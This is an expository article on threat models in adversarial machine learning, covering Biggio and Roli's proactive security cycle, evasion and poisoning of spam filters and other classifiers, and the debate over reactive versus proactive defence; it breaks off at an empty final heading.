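# Threat models for adversarial machine learning and the proactive security cycle of Biggio and Roli

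## Why learning systems need a model of their attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately mislead systems that learn from data, and how designers can make those systems harder to mislead. Early work dealt with spam filters, intrusion detectors and fingerprint readers, but since about 2014 most attention has gone to neural networks. A central tool of the field is the threat model, a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows about the system and can change. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, of the University of Cagliari in Italy, built the proactive security cycle around the threat model. In this design routine, designers simulate attacks on their own system and prepare defences before they release it.

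### A spam filter as a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For a spam filter, the classes are spam and legitimate mail. The program works on numbers, so a first step converts each message into a list of numbers called its features. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) describe the usual procedure in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*. Software reduces the message to plain text, the designer compiles a vocabulary from a collection of example messages, and each message becomes a list with one entry per vocabulary word. In the simplest version, the entry is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise. This representation is called a "bag of words" because it discards word order.

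Many text filters are linear: they give every word a weight and add up the weights of the words present. With features x₁ to x_d, weights w₁ to w_d and a constant w₀, the score of a message is

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d,

and the filter marks the message as spam when the score is zero or more. Suppose "cheap" has a weight of 2, "pills" 3, "meeting" −2 and "attached" −1.5, and w₀ is −1. A message whose only vocabulary words are "cheap" and "pills" scores 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 and goes to the spam folder.

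To train the filter, the designer gathers messages that people have already labelled, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the filter makes few mistakes on them. A loss function measures how bad each mistake is. One common choice, the logistic loss, is log(1 + e^(−g)) for a spam message with score g. The loss is about 0.02 for spam that scores 4, and about 1.70 for spam that scores −1.5 and so gets past the filter. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, write L(D, w) for the loss of a classifier with parameters w on a data set D. Training usually minimises that loss plus a regularisation term, which typically penalises large weights so that the filter does not rely too heavily on quirks of the examples.

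The designer then tests the filter on labelled messages that the algorithm has not seen, counting the spam that got through (false negatives) and the legitimate mail that the filter blocked (false positives). Users mind false positives far more, since losing a message from a client is worse than receiving one more advertisement.

### The assumption that an attacker breaks

A test result is worth having only if next month's mail resembles the mail in the collection. The technical name for this is the stationarity assumption: the data that the classifier meets in use follow the same probability distribution as the data that the designer collected. In the notation of Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, it amounts to

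p_tr(X, Y) = p_ts(X, Y) = p_D(X, Y),

where X stands for the features and Y for the class, and the subscripts refer to the training data, the test data and the original collection D.

Cross-validation is the standard way to estimate how well a classifier will do. The designer splits the collection into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served once as the test. The average of the five results is a fair forecast for new messages, as long as they come from the same source.

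Spammers are a different kind of source because they can send trial messages to their own accounts, see which ones arrive and rewrite the rest. The mail reaching the filter therefore comes to depend on the filter. The rewritten messages are missing from the designer's collection because nobody had written them when the designer gathered it, so neither reshuffling the collection nor adding more mail from the same period will produce them.

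An experiment by Biggio and colleagues shows how much cross-validation and similar methods can miss when a classifier faces an attacker. They trained eight linear spam filters on 10,000 emails from a public corpus and tested them on the next 10,000 in order of arrival. The filters used two learning algorithms and vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words, and they performed so alike on unmodified mail that a designer could have picked any of them. The researchers then let a simulated spammer add or disguise words in each spam message. As the number of allowed changes grew, the filters' performance diverged in a way the ordinary test had not revealed, and logistic regression with 20,000 words held up clearly better than the other seven. Once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, all the spam got through. The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter, which few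 real spammers do, so the figures describe a bad case.

Mail also changes without any attack, as new topics and correspondents appear, and this drift violates stationarity too. Biggio and colleagues treat it as a separate problem. A designer dealing with drift wants to know how quickly the classifier recovers after the data have changed, whereas one facing an attacker wants to know beforehand which changes would do the most harm, because the attacker will be looking for them.

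### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies the "good word attack", in which a spammer inserts or appends words that are typical of legitimate email. In the toy filter above, writing "che4p" for "cheap" takes 2 off the score, and adding "meeting" and "attached" takes off another 3.5. The filter's weights have not changed, but the message now scores −1.5 and lands in the inbox, where the recipient can still read it as an offer of cheap pills.

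A poisoning attack alters a model's weights through its training data. Many spam filters retrain on the mail they receive, so anyone who can send mail can add to that data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes, an open-source filter, useless. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and the messages enter the training set labeled as spam. After the next retraining, the filter counts those words as evidence of spam and sends legitimate mail that contains them to the spam folder. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a milder test from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University added common English words to spam. In one of their two runs, the share of blocked messages that really were spam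 (the filter's precision) fell from 84% to 67%.

A privacy attack extracts confidential information from the system. Biggio and colleagues give the example of a biometric system, which recognises people by face or fingerprint. The attacker submits a series of samples, notes which the system accepts, and uses the results to reconstruct an enrolled user's face or fingerprint in as few attempts as possible.

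### What a claim of security has to specify

In computer security, a threat model specifies which attackers a defence is meant to stop. Disk encryption protects the files on a laptop that is stolen while switched off, but it does little against someone who has already installed a program that records the owner's password. The claim that the laptop is "secure" therefore can't be tested unless it specifies the attacker. The same applies to a machine learning model, because a spam filter may withstand a spammer who guesses which words make a message look legitimate but fail against one who has read the filter's weights.

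Biggio and Roli recount a case in which the omission misled careful researchers. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. The detector was a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, so its boundary between the classes could curve, whereas a linear filter's is flat. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They admitted they had no rigorous explanation, and suggested that the nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

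The attack, however, suited linear classifiers and was too simple for nonlinear ones. Biggio, Roli and their co-workers developed an attack on nonlinear models that follows the gradient. It computes how a small change to each feature would move the classifier's score, then changes the features that lower the score fastest. With this method they evaded nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used it on PDF detectors and found that the nonlinear ones were vulnerable after all. The 0.025% was a valid measurement of one particular attack, but it was misleading as a measure of attacks in general. Biggio and Roli conclude that researchers should compare systems under the same worst-case assumptions about the attacker.

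### The spam arms race

Threat models would matter less if attackers stood still. Biggio and Roli use the history of spam to show that they do not.

The first spam filters looked for keywords, so spammers misspelt them. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reports that John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, gave "V1agra" and "V i a g r a" as examples at a conference at MIT. Filters that learned from examples coped better because designers could retrain them. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) points out that a filter that has seen "che4p" often enough will learn it as another spam word. Spammers also padded their messages with words common in legitimate email to lower the spam score.

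In 2005 spammers found a way to avoid text analysis altogether by putting the message in an attached image. The body of the email could then hold harmless or random words. Fumera and colleagues found attached images in 4% of the roughly 21,000 spam emails they received between October 2004 and August 2005, and in 25% of those they received from April to August 2006. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* (Wang, Josephson and colleagues, 2007) reports that image spam rose from 10% to 35% of all spam over 2006. The levels differ because the samples do, but image spam was plainly growing fast.

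Defenders quickly responded in two ways. They stored a signature of each known spam image (a hash, or short code computed from the file) and blocked exact copies. They also used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text from images so that the usual text filter could examine it. Spammers evaded the signatures by randomly changing each copy. They shifted or cropped the image, added specks, or altered a few bits that no reader would notice, which gave each copy a different hash. To defeat OCR, they distorted the letters and placed them over noisy backgrounds. The results looked much like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles of warped text that websites use to keep out automated programs.

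The Cagliari researchers had predicted this, but not how soon it would happen. Fumera and colleagues wrote in 2006 that spammers did not yet obscure the text inside images but probably would, perhaps with uneven backgrounds or CAPTCHA techniques, and that the issue was not of immediate concern. By January 2007 they had received a CAPTCHA-like spam image in their own mail, which they printed in *The emerging role of visual pattern recognition in spam filtering* (Roli, Fumera and Pillai, 2007).

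Later that year, in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) tested a widely used filter that adds up the scores of many separate rules and marks a message as spam when the total passes a threshold, 5 by default. Its OCR module added 3 points when it found a spam keyword in an image. The researchers took 1,779 real spam emails, replaced the pictures with artificial ones and distorted them in increasing steps, always keeping the text readable to a person. At full distortion, the OCR module missed every image under two of the three techniques they tried and caught about 66% under the third. The complete filter, in its strongest configuration, still caught between 75% and 90% of the messages even where the module failed, because of its other rules. The attack changed only the pictures, so a spammer who also cleaned up the headers and links might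 have done better.

Researchers then trained classifiers on the visual features of the images, and image spam declined. Roli and colleagues say these defences may have deterred spammers, but that images may also have become too expensive to generate and send. *VBSF* (2025) deals with a later trick, "hidden salting", in which an email's formatting code makes the displayed message differ from the text that a filter extracts. It applies the OCR defence of 2006 to the whole email, rendered as an image.

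Roli and colleagues call this pattern reactive. The attacker studies the defence and gets past it, then the designer studies the attack and patches the system. Retraining on "che4p" helps only after messages containing it have reached people's inboxes. Roli and colleagues want designers to keep reacting to attacks but also add a stage before release in which they play the attacker. They expect this to slow the race, because each new attack should require more time and skill from the attacker.

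### The authors and their papers

The framework of Biggio, Roli and Giorgio Fumera grew out of their work on spam filters and biometric systems at the University of Cagliari. Biggio and Roli also have ties to Pluribus One, a Cagliari company. The framework's classification of attacks draws on a Berkeley group's taxonomy, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) set out in its mature form.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* in April 2014, states the framework in full, with worked examples from spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, an eight-page conference paper from 2013, summarizes it and adds one example, the poisoning of a face recognition system. Biggio and Roli returned to the subject without Fumera in *Wild Patterns*,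 which circulated in 2017 and appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2018. They wrote it partly to correct the many newer papers that dated the field from 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to how tiny changes to an image can fool a deep network. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, to work by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues on spam filters, and say that researchers on deep networks had been rediscovering known results.

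The two main papers present the framework slightly differently. The 2014 paper focuses on how an attack alters the distribution of training and test samples, and how a designer can generate samples that reflect that change. *Wild Patterns* states the attacker's problem as a single optimisation, extends it to deep networks, and adds a survey of defences.

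## The proactive security cycle

Roli and colleagues describe the arms race between attacker and designer as a loop of four steps, which they draw in two versions. In the reactive version, the attacker takes two steps and the designer responds with the other two. In the proactive version, the designer takes all four before releasing the system.

### Reacting to attacks

The spam arms race followed the reactive loop. A spammer studies the messages that no longer get through, forms a rough idea of which words get mail blocked, and uses it to write a new batch. The filter's designer compares these messages with the spam that the filter already catches to see how they got past, then retrains the filter or adds a feature that detects the trick. Once the updated filter is in use, the spammer starts studying it again.

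The designer works from real attacks and so doesn't have to guess what the spammer will try. But Biggio and Roli object that a designer who only reacts can't prevent an attack that nobody has seen before.

### Rehearsing attacks before release

In the proactive cycle, each step supplies the material for the next.

| Step | What the designer starts from | What the designer ends with |
|---|---|---|
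| Model the attacker | The planned system and knowledge of its field | A threat model: goal, knowledge and capability |
| Simulate the attack | The threat model and the collected data | Attack samples, mixed into the training or test data |
| Evaluate the impact | The classifier and the altered data | Its performance at each attack strength |
| Develop a countermeasure, if the impact is serious | Those measurements | A changed design, or a decision to leave it alone |

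In their 2014 framework paper, Biggio and colleagues work through the cycle with a network intrusion detector as the example. The detector is a support vector machine trained only on normal traffic to a web server, and it raises an alarm when a packet looks unusual. It represents each packet by the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in its contents. The designer has to choose a setting, γ, that controls how tightly the model fits individual training packets.

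Normal traffic changes, so a detector of this kind periodically retrains on traffic from its own network, which lets an attacker tamper with its training data. The attacker in the threat model wants as many intrusions as possible to pass as normal. He knows the features and the type of classifier, but not the training data or the learned parameters. He can add packets that make up as much as half of the training data.

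The researchers reasoned that the attacker would take a packet from a planned intrusion and shuffle its bytes. The shuffled packet would be harmless, so a filter that looks for working intrusions would leave it in the training data, but it would have the same byte frequencies as the real intrusion. To simulate the attack without building such packets, the researchers copied the feature values of 205 known malicious packets into a training set of 20,000 legitimate ones, in growing proportions.

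Without an attack, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01, so a designer relying on an ordinary test would have chosen it. But it performed worse than γ = 0.01 once attack packets made up about 1% of the training data. The performance of the detector with γ = 0.01 hardly changed until the attacker supplied more than 30% of the data. With γ = 0.5, the model forms a narrow peak around every training packet, including the attacker's, so intrusions that resemble those packets pass as normal. The countermeasure is to choose γ = 0.01 and accept slightly lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. The designer could keep γ = 0.5 if there were good reason to think that no attacker could supply 1% of the training data.

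The designer has to repeat the loop because a countermeasure creates a new system, which may fail in new ways. Biggio and Roli give an example from the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which they and their co-workers trained to recognise 28 objects. They added a defence that rejects any image whose features lie too far from those of the training images. The defence stopped only attacks that made small changes to the image. Under larger changes, the robot's neural network gave the altered image much the same features as genuine images of the wrong object, so the defence did not reject it. The defence also caused some more mistakes on unaltered images.

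In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) turn the cycle into a security audit procedure. The analyst repeats the evaluation for attackers who know more or can change more, and then for different scenarios. The procedure covers the first three steps of the cycle and leaves the countermeasure to the designer of each application. They expect that a designer who has seen the damage will have to choose consciously between releasing the classifier as it is and defending it first.

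That decision depends on the quality of the simulation. A designer who tries a weak attack will see little damage and skip the fourth step, much as the 0.025% result for PDF malware made nonlinear classifiers look safe. Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor told a 2022 seminar that many published defences had seemed robust only because the attacks against them had failed for other reasons, and that more rigorous tests later broke them. They partly blamed a lack of automatic tools for testing and debugging such evaluations, according to the seminar's proceedings, *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues.

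### The three golden rules

Biggio and Roli organise *Wild Patterns* around three "golden rules". "Know your adversary" corresponds to the first step of the cycle, modelling the attacker. "Be proactive" corresponds to the second, simulating the attack. "Protect yourself", which they take from the boxing film *Million Dollar Baby*, corresponds to the fourth step.

The third step, measuring the impact, has no rule of its own. Biggio and Roli discuss it under "know your adversary", where they introduce the security evaluation curve, a plot of performance against attack strength. "Protect yourself" also covers responses to attacks that have already happened, which fall outside the proactive cycle. A designer who follows all three rules therefore runs the proactive cycle before release and the reactive cycle afterwards.

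### Security by design and security by obscurity

A designer can make a system harder to attack by hiding how it works, which is called security by obscurity. Under security by design, the designer builds a system that should hold up even if the attacker learns its important details. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, connect the preference for security by design with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a defender should always assume the adversary knows the system.

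Details of a classifier are hard to keep secret because its decisions reveal some of them. An attacker who can submit inputs and see the decisions can train a surrogate model that imitates the classifier, then use it to prepare attacks. Gradient masking, a defence that hides the gradient an attacker would follow to lower the classifier's score, failed for this reason. Biggio and Roli point out that the attacker can compute a gradient on the surrogate instead, and the resulting attack often works on the original.

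Designers don't have to assume that the attacker knows everything, though. In their chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues accept secrets as a complement to security by design, provided the designer can justify each one. They note that researchers usually assume the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features. For instance, a mail provider has a fair chance of keeping its customers' messages private, but it can hardly conceal that a spam filter looks at words.

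The Cagliari researchers changed their terminology between papers. The 2014 framework paper presents the proactive arms race as the way to achieve security by design, and contrasts both with security by obscurity. *Wild Patterns* treats obscurity as one of two kinds of proactive defence, since a designer can also decide before release what to hide. The later usage is clearer because it separates when the designer acts from what the defence relies on.

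### Changing the earlier stages of design

A designer traditionally collects and preprocesses data, extracts and selects features, chooses a model, and measures its performance. The proactive cycle changes the last stage. The 2014 framework paper also sketches how the other stages might change, but leaves the details to future work.

If an attacker can influence the training data, Biggio and colleagues suggest adding a stage that finds and removes attack samples. This may work because, as Biggio and Roli observe, a poisoning sample must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect. The shuffled packets in the intrusion example contain no working intrusion, but their byte frequencies are rare in legitimate traffic, so outlier detection might find them.

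Features should be hard for the attacker to manipulate. A spam filter that matches words inexactly can recognise "che4p" as a variant of "cheap" without having seen it before. Biometric systems often also check for signs of a live person, so that they reject a printed photograph or an artificial fingerprint. The choice of features also needs protection, because an attacker who influences the data might steer the designer towards features that are easy to fake.

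A learning algorithm can't make up for poor features. If a disguised malicious file has the same feature values as a harmless one, no algorithm using those features can tell them apart. Biggio and Roli see the same difficulty in deep networks, which learn their own features. Two images that look almost alike to a person may be far apart in the network's internal representation, and one may be among images of another object. Retraining only the last layer doesn't change that representation, so the designer has to retrain or redesign deeper layers.

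Biggio and Roli consider model selection the stage most open to attack. Where the designer can't clean the data, they recommend learning algorithms based on robust statistics, which limit how much a few extreme samples can affect the result. The designer can also add simulated attack samples to the training data. Choosing γ in the intrusion example is a very simple case of security-conscious model selection, since it changes one number without changing the algorithm.

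Privacy comes last in their sketch. To counter hill-climbing attacks, which reconstruct a user's face or fingerprint from the system's responses, the paper points to privacy-preserving methods proposed for biometric systems. It also mentions randomising some of a classifier's parameters.

### The defences available to the designer

*Wild Patterns* classifies defences by when the designer acts and, for those prepared in advance, by whether they depend on secrecy.

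Proactive security-by-design defences are meant to withstand an attacker who knows the whole system. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues repeatedly retrained a spam filter on simulated attacks against it. Adversarial training of neural networks, introduced a decade later, is similar. Biggio and Roli call both heuristic because neither guarantees that the process will converge or that the result will be robust.

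Robust optimisation has a firmer mathematical footing. The designer chooses the weights w that give the smallest loss after the attacker has made the most harmful changes allowed:

min over w of [ max over (δ₁, …, δₙ) in Δ of Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·(xᵢ + δᵢ)) ].

Here xᵢ is a training sample, yᵢ its class, δᵢ the attacker's change to xᵢ, and Δ the set of changes the designer allows for. Solving one optimisation inside another can take a lot of computation. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved that linear support vector machines can avoid this, because the inner maximum equals the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on the weights. Ordinary regularisation therefore protects against some kind of attacker, and the form of the penalty determines which kind.

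In the toy spam filter, the largest weight is 3, for "pills", so changing one word can lower a message's score by at most 3. If the spammer can change only a few words, the matching penalty is on the largest weight. Training with this penalty spreads the evidence over more words, so the spammer has to change more of them to get the same message through. Researchers had already recommended even weights on intuition, and Biggio and Roli report that penalties derived from the theory can do significantly better than those rules of thumb.

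Another defence by design rejects inputs that lie far from all the training data. Otherwise, a classifier has to assign a class even in regions where it has seen no examples, and an attacker can exploit these regions. The designer can draw the boundary around known examples more tightly, but the system will then reject more legitimate inputs. Combining several classifiers can also help, although combining them poorly may make the system less secure.

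Proactive defences by obscurity target attackers who must probe the system to learn about it. A designer can vary when and where training data are collected, use classifiers that are difficult to reverse-engineer, restrict access, watch for suspicious series of queries, or randomise the system's answers. Sethi and colleagues mention a filter that answers correctly with probability 0.8, which confuses attackers but also gives the wrong answer for one in five ordinary inputs. Biggio and Roli leave open how far randomisation prevents an attacker from training a good surrogate.

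Reactive defences remain part of the cycle. Designers can detect new attacks sooner by sharing information or by running honeypots, deliberately vulnerable services that attract spam and malware for study. They can retrain the classifier frequently, perhaps using software that detects changes in the data. Experts should also check the classifier's decisions against the training data and the true labels.

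Frequent retraining is difficult in practice. The 2022 seminar's working group on malware detection noted that retraining from scratch takes a lot of resources and requires the designer to keep all the old data. Updating the model on new samples alone takes fewer resources, but the model may then miss malware it used to detect. This loss is easy to overlook because average accuracy can rise at the same time. In a talk at the same seminar, Fabio Pierazzi added that labelling new samples is extremely resource-intensive in security work. A designer can quarantine uncertain cases, but somebody then has to examine them.

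### The case for learning from attacks

Designers in the Cagliari framework simulate attacks in advance because reacting to real ones comes too late. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, challenge the assumption that this makes proactive defence better. They prove that, under certain conditions, a defender who learns sensibly from past attacks does almost as well as one who had full knowledge from the start and chose the best fixed defence.

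Their defender is a company's chief information security officer, who must divide a budget B among many weak points. The model represents the company's systems as a graph. Each vertex is a state that the attacker can bring about, such as control of the web server or of the customer database, and carries a reward for the attacker. Each edge e is a move from one state to another. The defender spends an amount d(e) on guarding it, and its "attack surface" w(e) measures how hard it is to guard. An attack a is a path through the graph, and it costs the attacker

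cost(a, d) = Σ d(e)/w(e), summed over the edges in the path.

The attacker's profit is the sum of the rewards along the path minus this cost. Barth and colleagues also study the return on attack, which is the rewards divided by the cost. In each round of play, the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which path it was. The defender knows nothing about edges that nobody has attacked and never learns the rewards.

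The defender gradually moves money towards edges that attackers have used. Each attack through an edge multiplies that edge's weight by (1/β)^(1/w(e)), where w(e) is the edge's attack surface and β is a number below 1. The defender then divides the budget in proportion to the weights. If two edges have an attack surface of 1 and equal shares of the budget, and β stays at 0.8, one more attack through the first edge multiplies its weight by 1.25 and raises its share from 50% to about 56%. Five in a row raise it to about 75%. A much smaller β would move nearly the whole budget to the most recently attacked edge, the kind of overreaction for which reactive security is criticized.

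After T rounds on a graph with |E| edges, the attacker's average profit against this defender exceeds the average profit against any fixed defence by at most

B√(log|E| / 2T) + B(log|E| + m)/T,

where m is the average of 1/w(e). In the full rule β moves towards 1 as the rounds go by, and the bound depends on that schedule. With 100 edges, each with an attack surface of 1, the bound comes to about 21% of the budget per round after 100 rounds and about 5% after 1,000. It keeps shrinking towards zero.

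The guarantee for the return on attack takes longer to become useful. If just one of those 100 edges leads out of the starting point, the formula requires about 47,000 rounds to guarantee a result within 10% of the best fixed defence. The rule may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A large mail provider reaches that many rounds quickly, but a firm that suffers a few break-ins a year never will.

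Reacting can also beat planning when the planner has misjudged the attacker. For example, ten databases may look equally attractive when only one holds anything the attacker wants. A planner who doesn't know which one has little choice but to spend a tenth of the budget on each. The attacker's return is then ten times what it would be if the whole budget had gone to the right one. A reactive defender learns which database matters by watching where the attacks go.

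The result assumes that no single attack is catastrophic. Barth and colleagues accept that reactive defence is a poor answer to catastrophic attacks, since the defender has no "next round" in which to apply the lesson. The result also assumes that the defender can move the budget without penalty and see what attackers have done. Finally, it assumes that each extra unit of spending raises the attacker's cost by a fixed amount, which fits a manager's overview better than the repair of a single bug.

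The Cagliari group largely accepts the result. Benjamin Rubinstein co-wrote both the paper that proved the theorem and the support vector machine chapter, where a footnote acknowledges that reactive approaches can compete with proactive ones in "certain abstract models". In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli go further, citing Barth and colleagues for the view that reactive strategies may be more convenient and effective than purely proactive ones in some applications.

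However, defenders of a machine-learning system can't always move their budget without penalty or see what attackers have done. The first condition requires updating a classifier against new attacks without weakening it against old ones, and a model that stops detecting old malware after an update doesn't meet it. The second is easy to meet when users report spam, but harder when malware passes as a harmless program and nobody notices.

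Sethi and colleagues argue that proactive defences can make attacks harder to detect. In their two-dimensional synthetic example, a strict classifier accepts only inputs very close to known legitimate ones. This classifier is hard to evade, but an attack that succeeds must look almost exactly like legitimate data, so the defender struggles to notice it or retrain against it. A classifier that uses fewer features is easier to evade, but an attacker who evades it has learned less about what legitimate data look like, so the attack samples are easier to distinguish. They therefore propose hiding the importance of some features from attackers, which would make later attacks easier to detect and recover from.

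Their proposal relies on a secret and accepts easier evasion in return for faster recovery, which is a poor tradeoff where one successful attack would be disastrous. But it exposes a gap in the proactive cycle as the Cagliari papers describe it. The simulations in those papers measure how much damage an attack does, so a designer who follows them could choose the strict classifier without considering how long an attack would go unnoticed.

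### Attacks that nobody has imagined

A designer can simulate only attacks that someone has thought of. Roli and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't account for unknown or changing aspects of the adversary. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli borrow Donald Rumsfeld's distinction between "known unknowns", which we know we don't know, and "unknown unknowns", which we haven't thought to ask about. A threat model deals with known unknowns. Biggio and Roli consider unknown unknowns the real threat in many security problems and a primary open issue for their field.

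Simulating the worst case somewhat reduces the need to predict attacks. A designer who finds the most damaging way to change 20 words in an email doesn't need to foresee which 20 words a spammer will change, because no other choice within that limit can do more harm. The protection doesn't extend to attacks outside the limit. A text filter that could withstand any number of word changes would still have failed when spammers moved their message into an image, because its threat model covered only words.

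Biggio and Roli suggest that systems should detect inputs unlike anything in their training data and ask a person for help when necessary. This is the rejection defence again, and the iCub experiment showed that an unfamiliar attack can evade it by producing familiar features. They also hope that methods for explaining a classifier's decisions will help designers judge whether to trust it on unusual cases. Konrad Rieck was less hopeful at the 2022 seminar. He warned that different methods can explain the same decision in conflicting ways, that some reflect the data more than the model, and that an attacker can manipulate the explanation along with the prediction.

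The reactive defender of Barth and colleagues partly addresses unforeseen attacks. It starts with no list of weak points and adds each one when an attacker first uses it. An unforeseen attack therefore succeeds at least once before the defender can begin to raise its cost. A first success is tolerable for spam. Where it isn't, the designer can defend only against attacks that someone imagined beforehand and those that the system can recognise as unusual.

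## What the attacker wants

A designer imagining attacks must first decide what the attacker wants, because a lock that keeps intruders out may still be easy for a vandal to disable. Much of the Cagliari group's vocabulary for these aims comes from Anthony Joseph, J. D. Tygar and their co-workers at Berkeley, who classified attacks on learning systems in three papers between 2006 and 2011.

### The Berkeley taxonomy

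In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) describe attacks along three axes, using the example of a detector that labels network events as normal or as intrusions. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe or study the trained detector without affecting its training. The second is the security violation. An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the detector becomes useless. The third, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, which focus on one or a few points, to indiscriminate attacks, where anything in a broad class will do. For example, training the detector to ignore one particular exploit is a causative, targeted integrity attack, but it would be indiscriminate if the attacker were content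 to get any exploit through.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) tied the violations more closely to the type of error, with integrity attacks working through false negatives and availability attacks usually through false positives. It also added a cost function, which assigns a number to each combination of input, true label and classifier output. In these terms, a targeted attack concentrates the defender's costs on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate one spreads them over many.

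The 2010 paper illustrates the classes with spam. In one scenario, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that only records which words occur may let the pitch through once it has been trained on the harmless message as legitimate. The trick depends on the filter retraining before the campaign starts, and it would be harder with a word like "Viagra", which strongly suggests spam.

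Neither paper covers privacy. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added it as a third security violation and discussed it separately, because the attacker gains information instead of causing errors. Counting errors can't measure that, so they turned to differential privacy, a definition due to Cynthia Dwork. A randomised procedure M that publishes results from a database is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one row and any result t,

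log [ Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ] ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make a given result at most about 10.5% more likely. Even an attacker who knows every other record therefore learns little about that person from a limited number of results. The usual way to achieve this is to add noise, which makes the results less accurate.

### The goals of someone attacking a lock

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's goal by its security violation, attack specificity and error specificity. They treat influence as part of what the attacker can do.

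An office building might use a face-recognition lock. A camera sends images to a neural network, which outputs the name of one of 50 employees or "stranger". The front door opens for any employee, and the director's office opens only for the director.

An intruder commits an integrity violation if she gets the lock to accept her while it still works normally for everyone else. A vandal violates availability by making the lock reject employees until the company props the door open. Someone violates privacy by submitting photographs and using the lock's responses to reconstruct an employee's face. Under the 2006 Berkeley definition, an availability attack could include all the errors of an integrity attack. Biggio and Roli separate the two by requiring that an integrity violation leave normal operation intact.

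Attack specificity describes whether the attacker wants the system to fail for a particular person or input, or for any. A vandal's attack on the lock is targeted if he wants it to fail only for the director, and indiscriminate if he doesn't care who is locked out. The SpamBayes attack by Nelson and colleagues was indiscriminate, but they also tried a targeted version, the "focused" attack. In that version, the attacker wants the filter to block one particular email, so he fills his spam with words he expects that email to contain. He doesn't need to know the whole text. In one set of 200 simulated attacks, he guessed each word correctly only half the time.

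Error specificity describes whether the attacker needs the lock to make a particular mistake. At the front door, the intruder can pass as any employee, so her attack is error-generic. At the director's office, she has to pass as the director, so her attack is error-specific. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) introduced the distinction in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* because "misclassified" is ambiguous when there are more than two classes. The distinction mattered little in the Berkeley papers, since a filter that labels mail as spam or legitimate can get each message wrong in only one way.

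### Goals and the data the attacker controls

Biggio and Roli sort the main attacks into a grid according to the security violation and the data that the attacker can manipulate.

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion | No entry | Model stealing and model inversion |
| Training data | Poisoning that lets later intrusions through, including backdoors | Poisoning that causes as many errors as possible | No entry |

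The intruder attempts evasion when she walks up to the camera in a disguise designed to fool the network. In model stealing, also called model extraction, an attacker sends the lock many images and uses the outputs to build a copy of its network. In model inversion, the attacker uses the outputs to recover private data, such as an enrolled face. Availability poisoning is possible if the lock retrains on pictures taken at the door.

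To plant a backdoor, an attacker can tamper with a pre-trained network and publish it, hoping a company will build a product on it. The product works normally until it receives an input containing the attacker's trigger. Biggio and Roli reproduce an example in which a network misclassifies a stop sign with a trigger on it as a speed-limit sign.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoors from targeted poisoning. After targeted poisoning, the lock would admit one chosen intruder in her ordinary clothes, whereas a backdoor might make it mistake anyone wearing a certain hat for the director. The backdoor therefore also requires some control over the test data, because the intruder has to wear the hat, although the grid lists it only under training data.

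The two empty cells also represent possible attacks. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues suggested how someone might attack availability through test data alone. Filters that analyse pictures can take much longer than text filters, so an attacker could send masses of images to delay the mail. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this kind on learning components and suspected that an attacker with no control over training has better ways to cause a denial of service. For example, a vandal at the office could cut the power to the camera. For privacy attacks through training data, Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who supplies some of the training examples and tries to manipulate the system into revealing others.

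### Two meanings of "targeted"

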